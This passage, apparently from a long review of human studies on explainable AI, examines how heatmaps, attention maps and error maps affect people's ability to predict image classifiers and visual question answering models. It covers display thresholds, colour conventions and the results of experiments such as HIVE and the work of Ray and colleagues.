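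Thirty people saw masks, which show each pixel as either highlighted or not. Thirty saw contours, lines joining points with equal scores, as on a map of hills. The other thirty saw heatmaps with a continuous colour scale. Zhao and colleagues showed the nine versions together because, in early trials, people who saw them one at a time gave answers that varied widely and depended heavily on the order. People apparently judge highlights on images, as they do shading on words, partly by comparison with other highlights.

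To describe the fit, let $G$ be the area of the object and $S$ the highlighted area. Zhao and colleagues used three measures:

$$\text{object covered}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{highlight on object}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|},\qquad \text{overall fit}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

Suppose a dog takes up 40 patches of a photograph. One map highlights all 40, plus 120 patches around them, so only a quarter of its highlight is on the dog. A second map highlights 10 patches, all on the dog, so it covers only a quarter of the dog. Both maps have an overall fit of 0.25.

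People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. This preference for large highlights was strongest with contours and heatmaps. When the map covered too much, people accepted an average of 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it mattered more as the fit improved. Each 0.1 increase in overall fit added about 0.85 accepted versions with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks. For one polar bear, one person accepted six heatmaps while another accepted only three masks. The first person seemed to ignore the dimmer colours around the bear and overlook a dark gap between two bright areas on its body. In a mask, everything above the threshold looks equally important, so viewers cannot discount the weaker parts.

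Zhao and colleagues asked how well attention maps fit an object, not what the network had used, but their results suggest how people might misread a map. If a model relied partly on the lawn around a dog, viewers could dismiss the colour on the lawn as imprecision and conclude that the model had recognised the dog. A shaded word leaves less room for this mistake because the shading covers only that word.

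People also accepted fewer versions when the scores were spread over many values, especially if the map already covered too much. Contrary to expectations, they accepted more versions when the object had a complicated outline.

### How thresholds change the size of the highlight

The same scores can produce a small highlight or a large one, depending on the threshold. If a dog's head scores 0.9, its body 0.5 and the lawn 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 highlights only the head, 0.4 highlights the whole dog, and 0.2 highlights the lawn too. A viewer could draw three different conclusions about the same model.

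Zhao and colleagues found that people preferred low thresholds for maps that covered too little of the object and higher thresholds for maps that covered too much, because lowering the threshold enlarges the highlight. With heatmaps, the lowest score that received a colour made the biggest difference. A developer could therefore win more approval for an explanation by adjusting the threshold, without making it more faithful. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that predicts people's responses to each setting, and they leave the choice to the designer.

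Published methods use different rules for assigning colours. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a rule that gives the lowest colour to everything below the 80th percentile and the highest to everything above the 99th. About a fifth of the picture (some 10,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image) therefore stands out in every map, whether the model relied on one small area or the entire scene.

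*LibraGrad* (2024) describes a rule for vision transformers that removes negative scores, divides the rest by the 99th percentile, enlarges the map and caps values at 1. Using a percentile instead of the maximum protects the map from a single extreme patch, but not always from the outliers that Darcet and colleagues found. In a grid of 256 patches, the top 1% is two or three patches, so with six outliers the 99th percentile would still be an outlier's score.

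Text highlights can also have thresholds, and their scores often need rescaling. Jacovi and colleagues divided all their Shapley values by the highest, 0.405, to use the full range of colours. But a threshold on text can only add or remove whole words, while a threshold on an image can move the edge of a highlight from a dog's head to the grass behind it. Very pale highlights on text can also mislead readers. Some of Schuff and colleagues' workers treated a very light red as completely different from no colour, although the scores were almost the same.

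### What people expect colours to mean

People generally expect darker colours to mean larger amounts. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (Kim, Chinni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented data about sightings of alien animals. Participants used a colour key to decide which side of a grid showed more sightings. They did worse when lighter colours meant more sightings, and this effect grew when they also had to watch for certain phone messages. With unlimited time they became slower and less accurate, and under time pressure they more often failed to answer. Someone who checks an AI explanation while doing other work may have the same difficulty, although the experiment did not include AI explanations.

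Dark shading on a white page meets this expectation and a second one, that more opaque colours mean larger amounts. On a dark background the two conflict, and *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (2022) reports that people may then take lighter colours to mean more. A photograph can have dark and light areas side by side, so a bright overlay that is obvious on a shaded wall may hardly show on snow. This is an inference from studies of data graphics, which did not use overlays on photographs.

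The subject of a picture may also affect how people read its colours. According to *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023), the usual expectation can reverse when a light colour is strongly associated with the subject, as light yellow is with sunshine. On a photograph, a viewer might similarly mistake a green tint for part of the grass or miss a red tint on a fox.

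Few studies have tested how much a heatmap's display affects the way people use it. Müller found only two that varied the display among the 68 studies in her review. One was Yang and colleagues' experiment. In the other, *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) gave 16 doctors 18 X-rays of the spine, each with an AI diagnosis and a heatmap. Some doctors saw the usual red-and-blue scale, while others saw red maps when the AI had found a fracture and blue maps when it had not. Doctors with the usual scale were about 5 percentage points more accurate.

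That difference may not be due to the colours alone. Doctors with the usual scale could read the AI's diagnosis as text, while the others had to infer it from the colour of the map. The same doctors were about 4 points more accurate with finely detailed maps than with broad ones, but the two kinds of map came from different layers of the network and often highlighted different parts of the spine. With 16 participants, both results are tentative.

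In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked a much larger sample of 455 people to judge from a heatmap whether an image classifier was right. The heatmaps used three colour scales. Accuracy averaged 51.4%, close to guessing, although average confidence was 73%. With accuracy that low, even a large difference in legibility between the scales might not show up in the answers. The published tests also compare people with and without impaired vision rather than comparing the colour scales, so they cannot show that the scales worked equally well.

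Participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than other participants and found the task harder. The gap in confidence was larger with Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale. Evidently, making colours easier to tell apart does not always make people find a heatmap easier to use.

### Drawing on top of the evidence

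A shaded word usually stays readable, but a coloured overlay on a photograph can hide what the viewer needs to examine. If a model identifies a bird by its yellow breast, a red highlight turns the breast orange, and the viewer can no longer check its colour. Blurring everything outside the highlighted area preserves that area's colours but removes surrounding detail that the viewer may need in order to notice what the model ignored.

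Yang and colleagues compared a semi-transparent colour map with blurring and found no significant difference in how well people predicted the network's behaviour. But participants could also see the original photograph above the map, so the experiment did not test the overlay on its own. Famiglini and colleagues gave doctors a slider to move between the X-ray and the heatmap, which also kept the X-ray visible, but they did not compare the slider with a fixed overlay.

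Eye-catching parts of a photograph, such as faces, may also lead viewers to mistake a faint colour there for the main point of the map. Müller's review includes studies that tested maps computed without the model, which showed only eye-catching areas. In one study, people were worse at predicting the model's behaviour with these maps than with no map. In another, people classified images no better with real heatmaps than with these maps.

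These results show that a highlight on an eye-catching area can mislead or add nothing, but they don't measure how much a face changes the way people read the colour on it. For text, Schuff and colleagues could measure how much emotional words affected people's reading of the colours because they had assigned the colours at random. None of these image studies used random scores to measure the same effect for a face or a bright object.

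## Attention maps in visual question answering

Attention maps have a good chance of helping in visual question answering, because people know from the question what the model needs to find and can check whether the map highlights it. If the question is "What kind of truck is this?" and the truck is highlighted, the model has apparently attended to the right part of the image. The usual test is failure prediction, in which people predict whether the model will answer correctly. They don't see the model's answer first, because they could then just compare it with the picture.

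### Practice helped and maps did not

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers for *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). They used a 2016 model that picked each answer from a list of 1,000 and computed attention weights for both the regions of the image and the words of the question.

Each worker saw a single question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different images. Some workers did failure prediction, and others did forward simulation, picking the model's exact answer from its list of 1,000 options. For this harder task, the researchers paired the questions with random images, so a worker might see "What color is the umbrella?" next to a picture without an umbrella. The model still had to answer, and workers could predict its answer only if they knew how it tended to respond.

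The first 50 images were for practice and the other 50 were the test. During practice, some workers saw after each prediction whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. In the test, workers with this feedback predicted the model's exact answer 51.11% of the time, compared with 21.27% for workers without it. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. In failure prediction, feedback raised the score from 62.66% to 75.75%. Always guessing that the model was right would have scored 58.29%. Workers learned, for instance, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

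Some of the workers who received feedback also saw an attention map. Others saw a Grad-CAM heatmap or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. None of these displays made a statistically significant difference in either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found no significant effect when they showed the displays only in the test, to workers who had received no feedback, or only during practice, to workers who had.

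The attention display combined a heatmap over the image with shading on the words of the question. If the shaded words helped people and the heatmap confused them, the two effects could have cancelled out, so the study can't show which one people understood better. The results suggest that adding shaded question words is not enough to make an image map useful.

The groups were also small. *It Takes Two to Tango*, the study's precursor by Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), gives the same scores with and without feedback, and had two workers per question in each condition, or 14 people. A group of that size can reveal a gain of 30 points but could easily miss a gain of five. In the 2017 version, people predicted exact answers slightly less accurately with explanations than without. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they had noticed that the explanations could mislead,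 because it was easy to see patterns in them that weren't there.

In another part of the 2017 study, 88 people who had never used the model expected it to answer 75.46% of the questions correctly, but it answered only 61.52%. So people new to the model mainly need help noticing when it fails.

The heatmaps did contain some information about failures. In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict when the model would fail. It was right 65% of the time when given the question and general features of the image, and 73.14% when given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap. But the network had learned from tens of thousands of examples, while the workers had learned from 50, so the useful patterns may have been too subtle for people to find.

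### Why people trust a map that looks right

Ray and colleagues obtained a similar result with a transformer and investigated why. Participants' predictions of whether the model would be right were correct 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate predictions, so participants had a reason to use the maps if they could.

Ray and colleagues then measured how relevant each map looked. They ranked its 49 cells by brightness and correlated the ranking with a map of what people had looked at to answer the same question, taken from the data of Das and colleagues. When the maps were more relevant, participants more often predicted that the model would answer correctly. But average relevance was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the map highlighted the truck, but the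 model answered "pickup" when the picture showed a dump truck.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why such a map says almost nothing about correctness. Let $R$ mean that the map looks relevant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is right, given such a map, is

$$P(\text{right}\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(R\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})+P(R\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

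Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its map looks relevant for 70% of its right answers and 69% of its wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid R)=\frac{0.70\times 0.60}{0.70\times 0.60+0.69\times 0.40}\approx 0.603$$

Seeing a relevant-looking map raises the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 60.3%. If maps looked relevant for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the probability would rise to 75%. The increase depends on the gap between those two percentages, and there can be no gap even when maps look relevant very often.

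With the first set of numbers, a person who follows the map does worse than one who ignores it. Predicting "right" for relevant maps and "wrong" for the others is correct 54.4% of the time (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.31), while always predicting "right" is correct 60% of the time. Ray and colleagues' figures are average correlations, not percentages of this kind, and individual maps could differ even if the averages are equal. However, their participants did not benefit from any such differences.

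### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray and colleagues therefore designed a second heatmap, the error map, which marks the parts of the image that may lead the model to a wrong answer. They trained another network to predict whether the question-answering model would fail. This network received the image, the question, the model's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers. They then used Grad-CAM to find which parts of the image had contributed to a prediction of failure. For the dump truck, the error map also highlights the truck, which suggests that the model attended to the right region but may have misidentified what was there.

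Error maps differed more between right and wrong answers than the usual attention maps did. Their average relevance was 0.209 when the model was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. Two groups of participants saw error maps, each together with a new kind of attention map. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What people saw | All answers | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
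| No map | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Usual attention map | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
| Attention map from the best head, and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Attention map trained to look human, and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

Overall accuracy rose by about three points compared with no map, with most of the gain on the model's failures. With the best head, people's accuracy rose 11 points on the failures but fell 4 points on the successes, so they were partly just more suspicious of the model, but they were also better at telling its failures from its successes. Without maps, people expected a right answer in 64% of the cases where the model was right and 51% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 13 points. In both groups with error maps, the gap was about 20 points.

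The paper's abstract gives an expected improvement of 30%, which these averages do not support. The rise from 57.18% to 60.13% is a relative gain of 5%, or 41% if we count only the part of the score above the 50% expected from guessing. The introduction links the 30% to "helpful" maps, so the figure may refer to items selected for especially good maps. A person given these maps for ordinary questions should expect the smaller gain shown by the averages.

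Even the three points may not all be due to error maps, because no group saw error maps alone or with the usual attention map. The groups also judged different items. The scores in the table imply that the model was right on about 54% of the items in the first two groups, 47% in the third and 50% in the fourth. These differences make the overall averages hard to compare, but they don't affect the gap between right and wrong answers.

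The network that produced the error maps predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, ten percentage points better than the people who saw its heatmaps. Telling people the network's prediction might have helped them more than showing them the heatmaps, but Ray and colleagues did not test this.

### Human-looking attention

Ray and colleagues based the two new attention maps on opposite ideas about what makes a map helpful. For the first, they scored each of the model's 48 heads by how much the relevance of its map differed between right and wrong answers, and chose the highest-scoring head. For the second, they trained the failure-predicting network to reproduce human attention maps as well as predict failures. The resulting map predicts where people would look and does not show the model's attention weights.

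The human-like map was much more relevant, averaging 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.31 for the best head. But it separated right from wrong answers less well. Its score was 2.56, and the best head's was 3.87. (A second table in the paper swaps these two scores, but the discussion in the text supports this order.)

The difference arises because training rewarded the map for highlighting what people had looked at, whether or not the model answered correctly. A map that always highlights the truck looks equally convincing whether the model answers "pickup" or "dump". Making attention maps more human-like can therefore make them more persuasive without helping people notice the model's mistakes.

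When people also saw error maps, they did about equally well with either attention map. The error map probably supplied the information about mistakes that the human-like map lacked.

Ray and colleagues also showed that a map can score well without reflecting how the model works. The same bright spot in the centre of every picture scored 2.35, almost as much as the human-like map. The spot is slightly informative because the model tends to answer correctly when the relevant objects are in the middle. In another test, they showed the central spot when the second network predicted a right answer and a random map otherwise. This scored 14.51, far above any real map.

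That second trick is much like the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which shades content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. The artificial maps would probably help people predict the model's mistakes but mislead them about its reasoning. Ray and colleagues scored these maps but did not show them to participants.

### Two studies with positive results

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, found that explanations helped. They divided 90 people into six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations. The other five groups each saw something different: attention maps; attention maps they could edit; maps of whole objects; a mixture of boxes, object relationships and written text; or all of these. After every prediction, all six groups saw the correct answer and the model's top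 five answers.

Every explanation group predicted the model's correctness better than the control group did. The improvement was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. As in Ray and colleagues' study, explanations mainly helped people anticipate failures.

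Members of the control group averaged about 275 trials each, compared with about 122 in the attention map group. The extra practice should have favoured the control group, which makes the benefit of explanations more convincing. But the analysis appears to treat all 10,513 trials as independent, although predictions by the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are probably too low. Alipour and colleagues also tested the effect of having any explanation, which does not show how much attention maps contributed.

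Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. This fits Ray and colleagues' finding, since people may rate a map as helpful when it looks relevant and then expect the model to answer correctly. If so, the gain on wrong answers would have come mainly from explanations that looked odd.

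After seeing the model's answer, participants in the group with editable maps drew a new attention map, and the model answered again with the image features strengthened where they had drawn and weakened elsewhere. With practice, they got better at predicting this second answer. When predicting from the original map, they were more confident than the other groups but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest one reason is that participants could change how the model used the image but not how it used the question.

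The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than groups that saw only one. In interviews, some of its members said there was too much information, or that the explanations contradicted each other.

A second study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people could learn which kinds of question a model is good at. Participants saw 100 questions in blocks of four, one each about an action, an attribute such as colour, an object and how many things there were. After each block, they ranked the four by how well the model seemed to understand them. Everyone saw the model's top answers and its confidence, and half also saw attention maps.

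The researchers correlated these rankings with the models' actual accuracy on the four types. For an older model, the final correlation was 0.757 without maps and 0.805 with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.07). For a transformer, it was 0.611 without maps and 0.921 with them, a highly significant difference.

The transformer had nearly the same design as the one whose maps did not help Ray and colleagues' participants. Both results can be true. For example, if the maps for counting questions are often scattered, a person can learn from them that the model counts badly but still be unable to tell whether a particular count is wrong.

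Some of the close match between people's rankings and the true order for the transformer may be luck. Each group had only ten people. The transformer was also almost equally accurate on questions about actions (88.35%) and attributes (86.63%), a difference too small for anyone to notice from 25 examples of each.

### Attention maps from newer models

Few researchers appear to have run such tests on people using attention maps from the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Most have studied the models themselves, and their results suggest that a map that looks relevant is still a poor sign that the answer is right.

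Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the evidence needed to answer each question. They examined several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL. In the deeper layers, the models gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly. In one case, a model's attention was on the right part of the image, but it wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

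Liu and colleagues then used the attention weights to highlight the evidence in the image and gave the image back to the model, which consistently improved accuracy. The weights marked useful evidence that the model had not fully used, so a map could show where the answer was without indicating whether the model would answer correctly.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the model counted things in altered pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. The last layer's attention map highlighted the right details, but the model gave the wrong number, apparently because it relied on what it had learned about normal animals. A person who saw the map would have had good reason to expect a correct count.

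People might also judge a map by how concentrated it is, and trust an answer more when there is one sharp bright area. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They measured the spread of each map by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{s=1}^{n} m_s\log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is patch $s$'s share of the total attention on the image. Entropy is 0 when one patch has all the attention and highest when every patch has the same share. They also counted the separate bright areas. Across 3,090 items, neither measure told right answers from wrong ones: entropy correlated with correctness at −0.012, and the number of bright areas at 0.001.

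When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The maps therefore marked areas the models needed, but their sharpness did not indicate whether the models had interpreted those areas correctly.

A trained classifier got more from the attention weights than these simple measures did. Using all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, it reached an AUROC of 0.725, which is the probability that it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one. A classifier using the model's internal state at a single layer reached 0.956. The attention weights contained some information about mistakes, as did the heatmaps that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used to train their failure predictor, but a person looking at one averaged map would be unlikely to see it.

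Users can get a better warning of a wrong answer by asking the same question several times than by looking at an attention map. The companion paper *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement among ten answers correlated with correctness at 0.429. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Both papers used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones, whose attention maps might behave differently.

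He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested people with newer models in *Believing without Seeing*, but used written explanations instead of attention maps. Participants judged whether an answer was right without seeing the image, as a blind user would have to. The researchers gave each explanation a quality score based on the share of its claims about the image that another model confirmed and on how well it ruled out alternative answers.

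Showing people the product of the two parts raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This gain is much larger than the one Ray and colleagues found with error maps, but people who cannot see the picture have more to gain from a warning. On most of the tasks and models that He and colleagues examined, the score was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas Ray and colleagues' usual attention maps looked almost equally relevant for both.

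## Experiments with heatmaps in image classification

Most experiments on heatmaps concern image classification. An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so viewers have no question from which to work out which parts of the picture the model should use. Most of these experiments used Grad-CAM or similar methods, so they are better evidence of how people read attention maps than of how much a particular attention map would help.

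The same heatmap method can perform differently on transformers than on convolutional networks. *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) compared heatmaps from two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, made for 100 photographs, with the areas that people had marked as relevant. On the measure of overall fit that Zhao and colleagues used, the convolutional networks averaged 0.20 and 0.22 with XRAI, while both transformers averaged about 0.08. With Grad-CAM, the two transformers had the best and worst scores of the four networks (0.26 and 0.10).

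### Benefits, null results and costs

Müller's review covers the widest range of experiments. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55.3% found a positive effect, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found a negative effect. The percentages total more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Tiny effects also count the same as large ones, and only about half of the 68 studies in the review reported any statistical analysis. A developer therefore can't use these percentages to judge how likely a heatmap is to help, and the conditions under which maps helped are more informative.

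Müller separates tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. In tasks about the AI, people predict the model's output, judge whether it is right or look for a bias. In tasks about the image, they decide what the picture shows, such as which bird it is or whether a scan contains a tumour. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, usually when the model was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when the model was right.

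This reversal makes sense because the map has a different purpose in each kind of task. Someone checking a model needs to see when it is using the wrong evidence, and the map can only show this if the model is doing so. Someone diagnosing a disease needs to find the right evidence, and a mistaken model's map is likely to highlight something else. In an experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019) that Müller reviews, heatmaps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

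Among tasks about the AI, heatmaps helped most consistently with detecting a bias. Results were mixed when people had to predict whether the model would be right. Among tasks about the image, Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people classify pictures, whether easy or hard. For example, when Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the age of faces, heatmaps did not help and distorted heatmaps did no harm. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

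Müller acknowledges that the two kinds of task overlap. Someone who decides whether the label "beagle" fits a photograph is judging both the picture and whether the model was right.

### Four explanations for one picture

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. They tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the picture separately for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total. The prototype methods match parts of the picture to parts of training photographs. ProtoPNet shows a set of matches, and ProtoTree arranges them as a series of yes-or-no decisions.

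In the agreement task, people saw one explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one for the true class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people could not recognise a cardinal and ignore the explanation. The table gives percentages for photographs of birds, which are hard for lay people to tell apart, and for ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 mostly familiar categories.

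| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | True class picked, model right | True class picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 26.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
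| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

In the paper's main result, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The average was 61% for heatmaps and 58% for prototypes, so neither form kept people from accepting the model's errors. People accepted correct predictions more often, but for BagNet on ImageNet the difference was less than two percentage points.

The paper also reports that people picked the true class only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This matches the average of the heatmap results, but accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the model was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, people picked the true class 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked people which class the model had predicted, and when the model was wrong, people identified its prediction 53.6% of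 the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of which class the model had predicted, but almost no idea of whether the prediction was correct.

The BagNet results show that heatmaps can be hard to compare by eye. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so people only had to find the map with the most red and least blue. For bird images, they picked that map 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

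Because the class names were hidden, people without explanations could only have guessed, so HIVE compares people's accuracy with chance. This measures how much information people get from an explanation, not whether it improves on an ordinary display with a label. In a further test on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues told people the true label of each picture. When the model was right, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%, perhaps because they now looked for the map that best covered the named object.

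People still valued the explanations. They would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. After they learned how well they had done, their ratings of their own understanding fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

### Heatmaps compared with similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, used a more realistic display. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a convolutional network's label and confidence, and then accepted or rejected the label. One group saw nothing else. Three other groups each saw one type of heatmap as well: Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence) or a map of the most eye-catching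 object, computed without the network. A fifth group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture, according to the network.

A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

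| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps hardly changed people's accuracy, while similar photographs raised it by almost four points. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a person could see the mistake. A heatmap would typically have highlighted the bird whether the label was right or wrong. All groups saw three ordinary examples of the predicted class before each question, so the benefit came from choosing examples close to the picture.

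When the task involved dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps than with the confidence score alone. Lay people often could not tell the predicted breed from the true one, even when shown examples of the predicted breed. On adversarial dog images, adding any explanation tended to make people accept the network's mistakes.

The results look better for heatmaps when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the adversarial images and weight the others by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People were then correct in 84.79% of decisions with confidence scores alone, and in up to 88.77% when they also saw heatmaps. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was correct in 80.79%. For dogs, the same kind of program was correct in 81.14%, more than people with heatmaps but less than people with similar photographs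 (82.88%).

Part of the gain on ImageNet may come from people accepting more labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that most kinds of explanation had this effect. Suppose a heatmap makes people accept 5% more of the right labels and 5% more of the wrong ones, so it gives them no help in telling the two apart. If 80% of the labels are right, their accuracy changes by

$$0.05\times 0.80-0.05\times 0.20=+0.03$$

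or three points. If only a third are right, as in the full experiment, it changes by

$$0.05\times\tfrac{1}{3}-0.05\times\tfrac{2}{3}\approx-0.017$$

The same useless heatmap would appear to help in one test and harm in the other. An experimenter can distinguish the two effects by reporting results for right and wrong predictions separately, as Kim and colleagues did.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were correct in 76.67% of their decisions, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were correct in 68.00%. The groups are too small to establish which kind of explanation is better, but there is no sign that expertise made the heatmaps more useful. How well a heatmap covered the labelled object was at best weakly correlated with how well people performed with it. The highest correlation was 0.22, for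 Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlation for dogs was negligible.

### Predicting a network's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped people predict how a network would classify new pictures. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them: six in which it had found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

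People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per person in a test of 14 photographs. Showing people the network's scores for its top ten classes made no significant difference.

Across all participants, people correctly predicted the network's output for 79.4% of the animals it recognised, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures of 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These fit the overall accuracy of the group with heatmaps, so they probably describe that group alone. If so, people without heatmaps predicted about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses,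 and nearly all of the heatmaps' benefit was in predicting the network's mistakes, as in most of the tasks about the AI that Müller reviewed.

The heatmaps also changed what people thought the network was using. When asked to name features it was sensitive to, people with heatmaps named things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps. They mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this could mislead people if a network fails because a photograph is too dark, since a heatmap can only mark places in the picture, not its lighting. When the network misses an animal, the heatmap highlights almost nothing, so the viewer cannot see what the network would have needed to find.

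Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed the test that Fel and colleagues later used for CRAFT. They recruited 1,150 people and divided those who passed their checks among the same three tasks: huskies and wolves, leaves, and foxes. The husky and wolf network relied on the background, and the fox network often confused the two species. Each person studied five pictures with the network's answers, predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with fresh pictures. The heatmaps appeared only with the pictures people studied, so people had to learn a rule they could apply without them.

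With pictures of huskies and wolves, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's answers after five study pictures, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps. In the last round, the figures were 84.1% and 62.9%. People also did significantly better with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and with occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time. Maps of eye-catching areas did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

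On leaves, the best method was a plain gradient map. People scored 83.2% with it in the first round, compared with 70.1% with no map. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also helped significantly, but Grad-CAM did not. Its blobs can separate an animal from the snow behind it but may be too coarse to pick out the veins or edge of a leaf. On foxes, none of the six methods helped.

### Heatmaps from vision transformers

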